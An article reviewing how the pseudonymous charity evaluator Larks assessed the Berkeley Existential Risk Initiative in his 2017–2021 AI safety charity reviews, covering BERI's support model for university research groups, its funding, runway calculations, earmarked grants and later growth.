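# Larks' yearly evaluations of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, 2017 to 2021

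## BERI's support model and how Larks judged charities

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that gives free practical help to university research groups working on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. It hires people for these groups, buys them equipment and pays their contractors, mostly where the university would do so slowly or not at all. From 2017 to 2021, Larks, a pseudonymous writer with a background in institutional investment, assessed BERI in his yearly review of charities working on AI safety, the field that tries to stop advanced AI from causing catastrophes. He wrote for donors who wanted to give sensibly without interviewing researchers themselves.

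Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded BERI in 2017. Sawyer Bernath, who had managed production at an optics manufacturer and a robotics company, later took over, though sources differ on when. The EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives 2020 as his start date in its entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. FAR.AI, a research organisation on whose board he sits, lists him as executive director from 2019 to 2024 in its profile *Sawyer Bernath*. A handover around the end of 2019 would fit both dates. Elizabeth Cooper, previously the deputy director, now leads BERI. The core staff has always been tiny. When BERI advertised for a new deputy in April 2026, it said the job combined what would be five or six roles at a larger organisation, and that it wanted someone who would eventually take charge.

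Most of the early money came from a few large donors. By July 2022, on the EA Forum entry's figures, BERI had received:

- more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype
- more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, which advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna on their giving
- more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which took over BERI's own grantmaking in 2019
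- $100,000 from the Future Fund, a short-lived foundation built on the profits of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX
- about $5 million from everyone else

That comes to roughly $17 million. Tallinn was also the SFF's largest funder, so as much as half of the total may ultimately have come from him. It is harder to know who gave the last $5 million, because BERI names donors only with their permission, according to its *Transparency* page.

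BERI's first three long-term partners were all university centres. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Its researchers do technical work on machine learning, especially inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what people want by watching what they do. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Tallinn, BERI's biggest donor, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. It studies a wide range of dangers, including AI, and gives some advice to parliaments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. FHI was the broadest of the three, with work on AI, biological risks and the ethics of the far future. Like other university research groups, it depended heavily on its host. By late 2021 Oxford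 had barred FHI from raising money, for reasons Larks could not find out, and the institute closed in 2024.

### From a request to a hire

Donors usually fund a university group through a direct grant to the university, which holds the money for the group. The group then spends it under the university's rules on hiring and purchasing. BERI instead keeps the money outside the university, employs people or buys things itself, and makes them available to the group.

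BERI runs application rounds for university research groups and individual academics. It takes newcomers on as trial collaborations, which are smaller, provisional versions of its standing collaborations. Once accepted, a group asks BERI for what it needs. In a call for new trial partners, BERI listed equipment, software, food and the use of an Uber account among the common requests. A research grant may not allow small expenses such as lunch at a workshop.

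Larks called this a pull model, in which BERI supplies what a group asks for and the group chooses its own projects. He thought BERI would seldom refuse a request unless it was illegal. When a group asks for a person, BERI's staff run the hiring round, sign the contract and handle the pay and paperwork. The new hire works inside the research group and has no part in running BERI. This support takes up a good share of a very small staff's time. Over one twelve-month period, the deputy director spent 35% of her hours on direct support, including check-in calls, hiring rounds, reimbursements and purchases.

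In the same April 2026 notice, BERI advertised for a part-time executive research assistant at the Princeton Safe Robotics Laboratory, which Jaime Fernández Fisac runs. The lab wanted someone with some background in robotics or AI to help with research operations, publications and outreach. The job was remote and paid $35 to $50 an hour, starting at 10 hours a week for an initial six months. BERI strongly expected to extend it if the fundraising went well. Six months at 10 hours a week is about 260 hours, which would pay between $9,100 and $13,000.

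If the lab had hired through its university, the department would typically have needed an approved post, a pay grade and a budget line before it could advertise, even for 260 hours of work. Some rules make short jobs harder still. The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford group, told Larks that it had to fund every employee fully for several years. Under a rule like that, a lab that needs an engineer for six months must first find several years of salary.

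Open Philanthropy gave much the same reason for a $403,890 grant for BERI's work with CHAI, made in BERI's first year. It had the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend flexibly on technical and administrative support. BERI had already provided CHAI with web development and help with events, and the grant was also meant to cover research engineers, software developers and illustrators. A later Open Philanthropy grant of $705,000 over two years included a year of funding for machine learning researchers BERI had hired for CHAI.

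The best direct evidence of how much time BERI's support saves is a survey it ran in January 2022. BERI wrote to 58 people across its 14 university collaborations and got 28 anonymous replies. On average, respondents said that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or with more effort on their part. They said BERI had made 1% of the projects slower or harder. One respondent praised its help with processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". A less happy respondent had left their organisation and found that their work no longer qualified for support.

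These numbers are probably skewed in BERI's favor. BERI chose whom to ask, leaned towards people it had helped recently, and heard back from about half of them. The averages also count each respondent equally, whether BERI had helped with one project or ten, and nobody can really check what would have happened to a project without help. But I would not expect this skew to reverse the basic pattern, which is that BERI speeds work up more often than it makes work possible.

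BERI has since added fiscal sponsorship, taking in and managing money for projects that have no legal entity of their own. It worked with 37 university groups when it published its goals for 2024, and Open Philanthropy gave it $70,000 to expand that year's intake. By April 2026 it counted more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. BERI says on its home page that it has spent over $33 million on programmes since 2017.

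### How Larks compared charities

Larks likened his job to a securities analyst's and to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. He compared each organisation's output over the year with its budget. The 2021 review, for example, covered work from December 2020 to the end of November 2021. He read a large number of papers, wrote a paragraph on many of them, and relied on his own judgement to make the comparison, never turning it into a score.

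Dividing a charity's output by its budget gives a donor some idea of what last year's money achieved on average. But the donor is deciding about next year's money, and a group that already has all it can use may do nothing extra with another gift. Larks knew this, which is partly why he also looked at each charity's reserves. He admired the safety team at Google's DeepMind, for example, but saw no way for an individual donor to help it.

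Larks gave papers more weight than outreach, partly because they are easier to measure. If interest in AI safety grows over a year, it is very hard to tell who deserves the credit. He also thought that progress had to come from persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work persuades them better than campaigning does. In his view, solving interesting problems brings prestige, which attracts new researchers who go on to solve more problems. He suspected that policy outreach to the general public did more harm than good. Readers who disagree with him about that have reason to give his rankings less weight. His approach is also hard to apply to a charity like BERI, whose work is mostly support.

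Larks also put more weight on past results than on impressions of people. He thought many funders look for one brilliant person who "gets it" and back that person. He saw some merit in this but worried that it favours good talkers and the funder's friends. He accepted that his own approach disadvantages new organisations, which have no past results to show. He argued that people who know a new group well should fund it first, and that larger pools of money from less expert donors should follow once there is a record to check, much as a start-up raises private money before it sells shares to the public. As a concession to funders who judge people, he began asking organisations who had joined or left, and found them much more willing to mention arrivals than departures.

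Larks relied mostly on public information, plus emailed answers to a few simple questions. This made his work easier to check and less dependent on whom he knew. It also meant that he missed what people in the field said in private documents, as he told readers. Before publishing, he showed draft sections to the organisations concerned, 13 in 2020 and at least 22 in 2021, including BERI both times.

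Larks became less independent over the course of these evaluations. In 2020 he could list his ties in a few lines, including his wife's contract work for Open Philanthropy, a funder of BERI. In 2021 he had many conflicts of interest that he could not disclose individually, and he told readers to assume that he might have one with any organisation in the review. The warning was honest, but readers could not tell from it which verdicts to trust less.

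### Reserves and the hidden verdict

For reserves Larks used a simple formula, which gives a charity's runway in years:

runway = (cash + pledged funding) ÷ next year's planned budget

At the end of 2021, the careers charity 80,000 Hours had about $6.6 million and planned to spend $3.6 million in 2022, so it had enough for 1.8 years. AI Safety Support, a young group that coached people entering the field, had $440,000 and planned to spend $650,000. That was enough for 0.7 years, so on these figures it needed money sooner than 80,000 Hours.

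The formula divides by planned spending, so ambitious plans make a charity look short of money. AI Safety Support, for example, had spent only $170,000 in 2021, and at that pace its cash would have lasted more than two and a half years. The figure means little for some university groups, because they have to set aside several years of salary for each person they employ. Larks called the results suggestive only and used them as a rough measure of urgency.

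He did draw one rule of thumb from them. If a charity asked for money because it wanted much more than about 18 months of runway, he did not find the request fully convincing. Charities have a fair reason to want reserves, since a charity is hard to build and a run of bad luck with donors can destroy it. But money held in reserve is not yet being used, and a charity with very deep reserves no longer has to convince donors that its work is good. Eighteen months is also enough to get from one giving season to the next. A charity that enters December with a year of reserves and raises six more months' worth will still have six months left the following December, when it can ask again.

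Each review ended with Larks' decision about his own donations. In 2020 and 2021 he printed it in rot13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that BERI becomes OREV. Applying the cipher again restores the original text, which any reader could do in seconds with a free tool. Larks wanted readers to go through the evidence and reach their own view before they saw his, and strongly recommended that they do so. If the decision had been in plain English at the end of a very long document, many would presumably have scrolled straight to it.

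## What each review said about BERI

Larks left BERI out of his 2017 review. In 2018 he wrote about it but removed the text when BERI asked him to. His first surviving description dates from 2019, and he first leaned towards donating to it in 2020.

### 2017: no mention of BERI

Larks' December 2017 review did not cover BERI, which was still in its first year. It had sections on six organisations and a line or two on three more. Larks mentioned BERI's founder, Andrew Critch, only for a paper he wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that does mathematical work on AI safety. In it, Critch worked out how an AI should serve two owners who disagree about the facts.

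Larks did not explain the omission. But a charity with no past results was bound to do badly under his method, and that year he looked "virtually exclusively" at papers. BERI would contribute to a paper by providing an engineer or an assistant.

Larks also gave no money to the three centres that became BERI's first long-term partners. FHI had asked him not to assess it, which disappointed him because he thought it would have been a strong candidate. CHAI had enough funding for the time being. CSER had a budget of around £750,000 a year and needed to raise more before its grants ran out in 2019, but he did not choose it.

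In 2017, Larks was already hiding his donation decisions in rot13. According to the decoded text, he was making significant donations to MIRI and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a tiny research group that spent about $117,000 that year. He planned a much smaller gift to AI Impacts, which studies how fast AI is likely to progress.

### 2018: the section BERI asked him to remove

In 2018 Larks published a section on BERI, then replaced it with a short notice after BERI asked him to remove it. He wrote that he was "reluctantly complying" as a professional courtesy, and that he rescinded "any suggestion that BERI may be a good place to donate". He apologised to readers for the inconvenience.

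Larks did not say why BERI had asked, and nobody gave a reason in the comments on the EA Forum post. He had sent draft sections to ten organisations, including BERI, before publication, so the request can't be explained just by BERI learning too late that he was writing about it.

The year before, FHI had made its request in advance, so Larks could tell readers that it had declined and still say what he thought of two of its papers. BERI asked after publication, when some donors may already have read the section and acted on it.

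In the notice, Larks withdrew any recommendation he might have made, but he did not warn donors against BERI. After the change, the post gave no opinion of BERI and no facts about it.

Larks' decoded decision for 2018 does not mention BERI, but he edited the post after BERI's request, so the omission is weak evidence of what he originally thought. In the remaining version, he gave to CHAI and GCRI and planned to reward individual researchers for good work they had already done. He held back from giving to FHI and the Global Priorities Institute partly because they had to fund a researcher's whole contract in advance, which made research there more expensive to support. BERI exists to get around roughly this kind of rule, so it is a pity that his view of it from that year is missing.

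### 2019: a description without a verdict

The 2019 review covered BERI again, apparently with its consent this time, since Larks sent it a draft as before and the section stayed up. He briefly described BERI's support for FHI, CSER and CHAI. He still named Critch as its leader in December 2019, so Sawyer Bernath had probably not yet taken over.

Larks reported mostly on BERI's grants. BERI had been helping Jaan Tallinn, its largest donor, decide which existential risk groups to fund. From December 2018 to November 2019 it granted $1,615,933, mainly to large organisations. The largest grant was $600,000 to MIRI, or 37% of the total. Larks did not comment on that choice, though he had stopped giving to MIRI by then. MIRI had decided to keep most of its research secret, and he felt he could not "in good faith" fund work that nobody outside could check.

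In mid-2019 BERI handed its grantmaking to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a donor-advised fund, meaning that its advisers recommended grants while a sponsoring charity held the money. BERI started the fund with about $2 million from Tallinn. The fund's advisers were the members of BERI's board.

The SFF ran two rounds before Larks published. In the first it gave $880,000 to six established organisations:

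- 80,000 Hours: $280,000
- LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI safety: $260,000
- the Future of Life Institute, which does outreach on existential risk: $130,000
- the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking: $110,000
- GCRI: $60,000
- CSER: $40,000

CSER could therefore get money from the SFF and practical help from BERI. The second round required written applications and funded a much wider range of projects, with 28 recipients. By 2020 the SFF was also distributing money from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and in one round that year it gave about $1.8 million. That was more than BERI had granted in the last twelve months of its grantmaking that Larks covered.

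BERI was left with its support work, about which Larks had much less information. He listed some papers that BERI had supported, but warned that he might have missed others. Researchers tended to name their university on the front page rather than BERI, so someone reading hundreds of papers could easily overlook BERI's role.

BERI told Larks that it was not seeking money from the public, and he did not say whether it deserved any. His decoded decision for 2019 also leaves it out. He chose CHAI again, along with GCRI, Ought (a research non-profit), and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants from the pooled gifts of individual donors. CHAI was the only one of BERI's three partners in 2019 that he wanted to fund. He thought CSER's research was not focused enough to justify a donation for AI work, and he doubted that FHI had much need of more money.

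### 2020 and 2021: from probable donation to second choice

By the 2020 review, BERI was asking the public for money and had taken on six trial collaborations. Larks wrote in the hidden passage that he would probably donate to it. This is the first favourable verdict on BERI still readable in the series, and it came three years after BERI was founded.

In the same review, Larks said the Future of Humanity Foundation, a special programme to provide FHI with infrastructure and support, reminded him somewhat of BERI. The Foundation gave FHI, one of BERI's oldest partners, a second source of much the same help. The EA Meta Fund, another pool of individual donors' money, had backed the Foundation.

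In 2021 Larks counted five main collaborations and ten trial ones. He donated to the LTFF and said BERI was probably his second choice.

BERI came second to the LTFF, a fund Larks liked with reservations, and ahead of all the research groups he had been reading for five years. He had long been unenthusiastic about the LTFF. In 2017 he noted that it had made one smallish grant related to AI safety and kept the other 96% of its money. He warmed to it in 2019, once it had new managers and was funding small projects that an individual donor would never hear about, but he still complained that too much went to large organisations, which donors could assess themselves. In 2020 this share was over a third, and he called it a mild "tax" on people who gave to the fund.

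A second-place ranking matters less if a donor gives everything to the first choice. It is still useful to readers who disagree with Larks about the LTFF or would rather not leave the decision to fund managers. But Larks hedged in both years and made no firm promise of money in either.

### BERI's finances

Larks reported BERI's finances in 2020 and 2021. He put its spending in 2019 at $3.5 million. The later figures were as follows.

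| | 2020 review | 2021 review |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2020 | $3.12 million | $2.8 million |
| Cash and pledged funding | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Next year's planned budget | $2.5 million | $2.0 million |
| Runway | 2.4 ÷ 2.5 = 0.96 years | 2.4 ÷ 2.0 = 1.2 years |

BERI's runway grew by about three months although it had no more money than before. It had simply planned a cheaper year.

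In both years BERI had less than the 18 months of reserves that Larks thought a charity could reasonably hold, so there was room for individual donors. Eighteen months at the budget planned for 2021 would have cost $3.75 million, $1.35 million more than BERI had. At the smaller budget for 2022, the gap was $600,000, less than half as large.

This conclusion depends on a rule that Larks had changed. In 2018 his limit was 12 months of reserves. A commenter pointed out that a charity with 12 months of reserves and one fundraising drive a year would come close to bankruptcy every year. Larks agreed that 18 months might be fairer and used that limit from 2019. Under the old limit, BERI's 1.2 years of reserves in 2021 would have counted slightly against it.

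The two figures for 2020 differ by $320,000, or about a tenth, most likely because Larks published the first in December, before the year was over, so it must have been partly a forecast. The same thing happened with MIRI in 2019, when Larks wrote that it had spent $6 million and its chief operating officer replied in the comments that the total would probably be between $5.5 million and $6 million. If BERI's case was similar, $2.8 million is the more accurate figure.

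BERI's total spending fell from $3.5 million in 2019, but its spending on everything other than grants may have grown. BERI stopped making grants in 2019, and its grants had come to about $1.6 million over roughly the same year. If the $3.5 million includes them, BERI spent only about $1.9 million on everything else in 2019. That other spending would then have risen by at least $900,000, or about half, in 2020, assuming BERI had no old grants left to pay.

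Larks did not say whether the $3.5 million includes grants. It seems more natural to assume that it does, since most charities count grants as spending. But it can hardly include both the ordinary grants and the $2 million that BERI gave to the SFF, which together exceed that amount. If it leaves grants out, the support work itself got smaller.

The end of grantmaking does not easily explain the later drop, from $2.8 million in 2020 to a planned $2.0 million in 2022. BERI was also spreading its budget over more groups, with nine collaborations in the 2020 review and fifteen in the 2021 review, counting its three original partners. The planned budget works out to about $280,000 for each of the nine and about $130,000 for each of the fifteen. This comparison is crude, because trial collaborations are meant to be cheap and BERI also has to pay its own staff. Still, BERI was growing mostly by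 adding small partners.

### Larks' conflicts of interest

Larks disclosed his ties every year. In 2017 he listed a summer fellowship at MIRI, an old job application to FHI, and friends at most of the organisations he covered. He had no friends at GCRI, and told readers who worried about bias to give GCRI extra weight. In 2018 he named BERI among the places where he had personal friends.

In 2019 Larks declared conflicts of interest with the SFF and Open Philanthropy and declined to judge either. He did not say what the SFF conflict was. He declared no such conflict with BERI, although he told readers that the same team ran BERI and advised the SFF. This mattered little in 2019, since he gave no verdict on BERI. In 2020 BERI's board was still advising the SFF, and he judged BERI favourably.

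None of this shows that Larks went easy on BERI. He had no reason to hide a tie to BERI while announcing one to the SFF. But donors usually want an outsider's opinion of the people in charge as well as of the work, and Larks was only partly an outsider to these people. His blanket warning in 2021 covered BERI.

Larks would normally have pressed a question that came up under the 2019 post, so readers did lose something when he stepped aside. One commenter asked why the SFF had funded Optimizing Awakening and Kindness, a group that runs retreats. Another had attended one of its retreats and decided that it was not quite effective enough for a donation. One of that round's grant recommenders replied that they had not backed this grant and could not really speak for it.

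### The end of the series

The 2021 review was the last. Larks had struggled to find time for the reviews since at least 2017, when he wrote that his day job had dramatically cut the time he could give them. In 2018 he blamed his omissions on procrastination, a computer game and a new job at a hedge fund. In 2019 he added "the miracle of life" and a second project allocating money to existential risk work, and invited people to get in touch if they wanted to help with the next review.

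The job was also getting bigger. He showed draft sections to four organisations in 2017 and at least 22 in 2021. Each one meant more papers to read, more emails about budgets and, quite often, another friend or colleague to disclose. He wrote these complaints while he was still producing the reviews, so they are only a partial guide to why he stopped. In 2019, one reader suggested that if Larks ever gave up, he should ask the team behind the *Alignment Newsletter*, a regular digest of AI safety research, whether they or anyone they knew would take over.

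## The case for giving through BERI and the doubts about it

Larks found BERI potentially "pretty attractive" because it could make university research more efficient without taking it out of the university. He wanted groups working on AI safety to stay connected to mainstream academia, since he thought the field would advance mainly by persuading other AI researchers. He thought CHAI did this better than many other organisations.

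But a university group also loses efficiency because the central university controls hiring, purchasing and sometimes fundraising. It loses more because its academics are fairly independent, so some of the money a donor gives for work on existential risk may go to other topics. Larks noted, for example, that not all of CHAI's research was about existential risk. BERI offered donors a way to support these groups "in a targeted fashion", by paying for extra engineers and assistants at groups it had picked for their work on existential risk. A department might spend some of a direct grant on other work.

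A group that finds its university too restrictive can also leave. In 2021 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), until then part of FHI, left Oxford because it wanted more operational independence and its founder, Allan Dafoe, wanted to take a job at DeepMind. Larks thought the only possible downside was a loss of prestige. A group that uses BERI gets some of the same freedom and keeps the university's name.

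BERI itself puts more weight on speed. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* grant report, Andrew Critch asked for $50,000 to start BERI and received $14,838. The report explained that because BERI did not belong to a university, it could help several organisations and act faster than a university could. Sawyer Bernath's *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (2022) gave examples of this speed, such as hiring a research assistant for a month on two days' notice or buying from a supplier that the university doesn't support. Bernath thought this was also good for morale, because researchers could get on with projects they cared about.

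Bernath doubted that existential risk researchers faced more bureaucracy than anyone else. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, replied that effective altruists working on the long-term future were much more likely to be at universities than those working on poverty or animals. If both are right, BERI's opportunity comes from serving many similar groups. A professor may need to pay a contractor abroad only once or twice in a career, but BERI can learn how and then do it for everyone.

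### Services and direct grants

A donor could skip BERI and give to the research group directly. Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy gave CHAI about $12 million in the year to November 2021, while BERI spent $2.3 million on all its collaborations in 2021. Even if CHAI spread that grant over five years, it would have $2.4 million a year, slightly more than BERI spent. CHAI could then hire plenty of engineers, if a lack of money was what had prevented it.

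Open Philanthropy's other grants suggest that money was not the only obstacle. After talking to professors and students, Open Philanthropy concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support, and gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI. Open Philanthropy had already funded CHAI through Berkeley and could have done so again.

Open Philanthropy also split its support for work on AI standards between a university and BERI. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, records a gift of $25,000 through UC Berkeley in July 2021 on its *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* page. It also lists the companion grant to BERI, which was $300,000, twelve times as much. The ratio doesn't prove much by itself, because the two grants may have paid for different things, but this would be a strange way to divide the money if BERI added nothing.

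While Oxford's ban on fundraising lasted, a donor could hardly help FHI with a direct grant, and FHI had also been through a hiring freeze. BERI, however, could accept money for its collaboration with FHI and hire people itself. Donors were already using this route. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists two gifts of $17,000 each from Jed McCaleb, one for BERI's collaboration with FHI and one, paid through BERI, for GovAI.

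This makes BERI look very useful, but extra money may not have helped FHI much at the time. Larks understood that FHI had enough money to last until it expected to resume fundraising. BERI could hire an assistant for FHI but could not keep it open, and FHI closed in 2024. So BERI probably helps most where a university is slow but basically happy to have the group. Where relations are worse, leaving the university looks safer. At the end of 2021, the newly independent GovAI had about $3.5 million, which it expected to last two to three years.

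### The pull model and the mission

Larks thought BERI let donors support university groups in a targeted way, which is in some tension with his view that it would almost never turn down a request. If academics drift away from existential risk, BERI will presumably support their new work too. In 2021, researchers at CHAI co-wrote a paper on how AI could serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and researchers at CSER co-wrote one on the ethics of using AI against covid, which Larks found "pretty unconvincing". There is no sign that BERI paid for either paper, but its pull model would not have prevented it from doing so.

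BERI answers that it vets the groups, checking that each group's mission is relevant to its own, and then trusts the researchers to know what they need. Larks accepted this and told donors who disliked the groups to give elsewhere. This division of labour is sensible because BERI had only one full-time core employee in 2021, who could not have judged every project at fifteen collaborations. Making researchers argue for each purchase would also have recreated the delays they came to BERI to avoid.

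Trial collaborations reduce the harm from choosing a bad collaborator. BERI can start small and expand the arrangement if it goes well, as it did with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Both had moved from trial to main collaborations by the end of 2021.

Still, if BERI rarely refuses a request, a donor's money is only as well targeted as BERI's choice of groups. In 2021 the trial partners already ranged from robotics labs to Yale Effective Altruism, a campus group. BERI had 15 collaborations at the end of that year, 22 in 2022 and 37 by early 2024, and in 2023 it took on twice as many new collaborators as in any previous year. This doesn't mean its standards fell, since the field was growing too and there were more good groups to choose from. But a donor who had looked through Larks' list of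 fifteen and liked it would have had to review a much longer list two years later.

### What an earmark changes

A donor who likes only some of BERI's partners can restrict a gift to them. Larks doubted that this would help much, guessing that "funging might be ~100% for small donors", meaning that an earmarked gift would have the same effect as an unrestricted one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that BERI has $1,000,000 of unrestricted money and plans to spend $200,000 of it on Lab A and $800,000 on everyone else. A donor gives $10,000 for Lab A only. BERI spends it on Lab A but now needs only $190,000 of its own money to reach the planned $200,000. That leaves $10,000 to spend on anything. If BERI divides this in the same proportions as before, Lab A gets another $2,000 and the other groups get $8,000. An unrestricted gift of $10,000 would have produced the same result.

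The earmark matters when the gift is larger than what BERI would otherwise have spent on the group. Suppose BERI had planned to spend nothing on Lab B, and a donor gives $250,000 for an engineer there. BERI has no planned spending on Lab B to cut, so the lab gains the full $250,000.

In 2020 the charity Founders Pledge gave $20,000 for BERI's work with CSER, according to Grantable, a website that lists grants. CSER was a longtime partner, and BERI would very likely have spent more than that on it anyway, so the earmark probably changed little.

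The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made a much larger earmarked grant to BERI in 2021, of $250,000. The fund's *December 2021* grant report says the money was to pay a software developer for 12 months. The developer would work for the computer scientist Philip Thomas on a library of Seldonian algorithms, which are meant to make machine learning safe and fair. The grant equalled an eighth of BERI's planned budget for 2022 and was nearly twice the average of about $130,000 per collaboration. Without the earmark, BERI would probably not have paid for this developer out of general funds.

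However, the LTFF made the grant because of Thomas. The fund manager liked the Seldonian approach, was less excited about the existing algorithms, and wanted Thomas to continue his work. BERI was a practical way to employ someone for him. The grant is therefore evidence that BERI's services are useful, but little evidence of whether BERI would spend unrestricted money well.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grant report shows that the fund also gave SERI $60,000 through BERI. Together the two grants came to $310,000, or about 6% of the $4.96 million that Larks calculated the fund gave out that year. So some of the money donated to the fund, his first choice, was reaching BERI's partners anyway.

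Small donors also have to consider how large donors will react, and earmarking a gift doesn't solve this problem. If a large donor plans to bring BERI's income up to $2 million regardless of what others give, a gift of $10,000 saves the large donor $10,000, and the small donor has in effect paid for whatever the large donor funds next. This is a real possibility at BERI, which may have received half its early money from one man. But BERI was asking the public for money by 2020 and held only about a year of reserves, which suggests that its large donors were not covering everything it wanted to do.

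### Dependence on one person

When Larks made BERI his second choice, Bernath was its only full-time core employee. If he had fallen ill or resigned, hiring and payments could have stalled at fifteen collaborations.

Researchers also seem to have valued Bernath personally. BERI published ten compliments from its January 2022 survey, and five of them praised the respondent's contact at BERI, presumably Bernath in most cases, for good judgement and quick replies. Those qualities are harder to hand over to someone else than a payroll system.

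BERI has since changed leaders successfully, as far as outsiders can tell. It hired Elizabeth Cooper as deputy director in 2023, which doubled the core staff to two. Bernath left in 2024, as his *Sawyer Bernath* profile shows, and now works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Cooper took over, and BERI kept growing. It had already survived one change of leader, at the end of Critch's time in charge.

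BERI's staffing is still fragile. It was looking for a new deputy in late 2024 and again in April 2026. In the 2026 advertisement, BERI said it expected the new deputy to be able to run the organisation alone within one to two years. It also planned to hire several more people over the next 12 months, which would help more than finding another person who can do everything.

Around the same time, BERI published its first blog post in nearly two years. A tiny staff that had just lost its director was probably right to pay people on time and put off the blog. But the delay left donors with less information when they had the most reason to wonder how the new leadership was doing.

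### Growth from 2022 to 2026

In the last figures Larks published, BERI expected its budget to shrink to $2.0 million in 2022. By 2023 it was spending $6.95 million, three times as much as in 2021, according to Cause IQ, a database of US non-profits. It had revenue of $7.27 million and 30 employees, most of whom must have worked inside the groups it supported. Its total assets of $6.99 million were about equal to a year's spending.

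Support for university groups can't explain all of this growth. In a 2023 call for new partners, BERI said it had provided over $6 million in administrative and operational support since 2017, which is less than it spent in 2023 alone. Cause IQ also lists ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS) among BERI's programmes. MATS, which is not a university group, pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for ten weeks. Supporting its scholars and running its events probably accounts for a good part of the increase.

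Donors should therefore be careful about applying Larks' verdict to BERI as it is now. When he assessed it, BERI was "essentially entirely focused" on helping researchers at universities and similar institutions. It now also manages money for independent projects. The argument about saving people from paperwork still applies to those projects, but the argument about preserving links to mainstream academia does not.

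The figures since 2023 come mostly from BERI itself and are imprecise. In April 2026 BERI said it had exceeded $8.26 million "in grants" in 2025, without making clear whether it had received or paid out that money. Its count of more than 115 active collaborations is also hard to reconcile with its home page. One passage there gave more than 115 as the number of groups and projects BERI had supported, another gave more than 105, and a third claimed more than 150 collaborations. If 115 is the number it has ever supported, fewer must be active now, since at least FHI has closed. These problems cast little doubt on BERI's growth, which is large on any of these counts.

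### Measuring BERI's effect

Larks usually compared an organisation's papers with its budget, but this hardly works for BERI because researchers do not always acknowledge its help. His 2021 section on BERI names no papers it had helped with. His favourable view rested on the logic of BERI's model, which is unusual for someone who put so much weight on past results.

Better acknowledgements would help only a little. If BERI paid for an engineer on a CHAI paper, someone would still have to decide how much the engineer contributed to the paper and whether CHAI would have found another engineer without BERI.

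BERI's survey of its collaborators addresses this more directly, but it counts projects equally, whether BERI set up an organisation or renewed a software subscription. One respondent doubted that they could have set up their organisation without BERI, and that one case might be worth more than a hundred reimbursements. The figure for harm also rests on only 23 answers to a question about projects that BERI had made slower or harder. Of those respondents, 22 said none and one said 20%, which gives the reported average of 1%.

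The demand for BERI's services is encouraging, but the services are free, so a group has reason to accept them even if they are worth far less than BERI spends on them. Charging groups part of the cost would give donors better evidence, but it would also bring back some of the university budgeting that BERI exists to avoid. An easier test would be to record how long the university would have taken to make the same hire or payment. BERI's staff already track their own hours closely, so donors could compare the time BERI saves with the money it spends.

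Outside assessments have mostly been about governance. Charity Navigator, which rates US charities, gave BERI full marks on checks based on its tax form for fiscal year 2024, such as having an audit oversight committee and making no loans to its officers. BERI also publishes audited accounts for 2017 and for every year from 2020 to 2023. This is good evidence that BERI manages its money properly, but it doesn't show whether BERI speeds up research.

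The decisions of well-informed funders are more relevant, though some are close to BERI. In 2021, for instance, Critch was on BERI's board and advised the SFF. Open Philanthropy was less close to BERI and kept giving, but its published reasons for its grants are brief, and BERI's staff reviewed at least one of these write-ups before publication. To judge BERI's effect on research, donors still have to rely on the accounts of BERI and the researchers it has helped for free.
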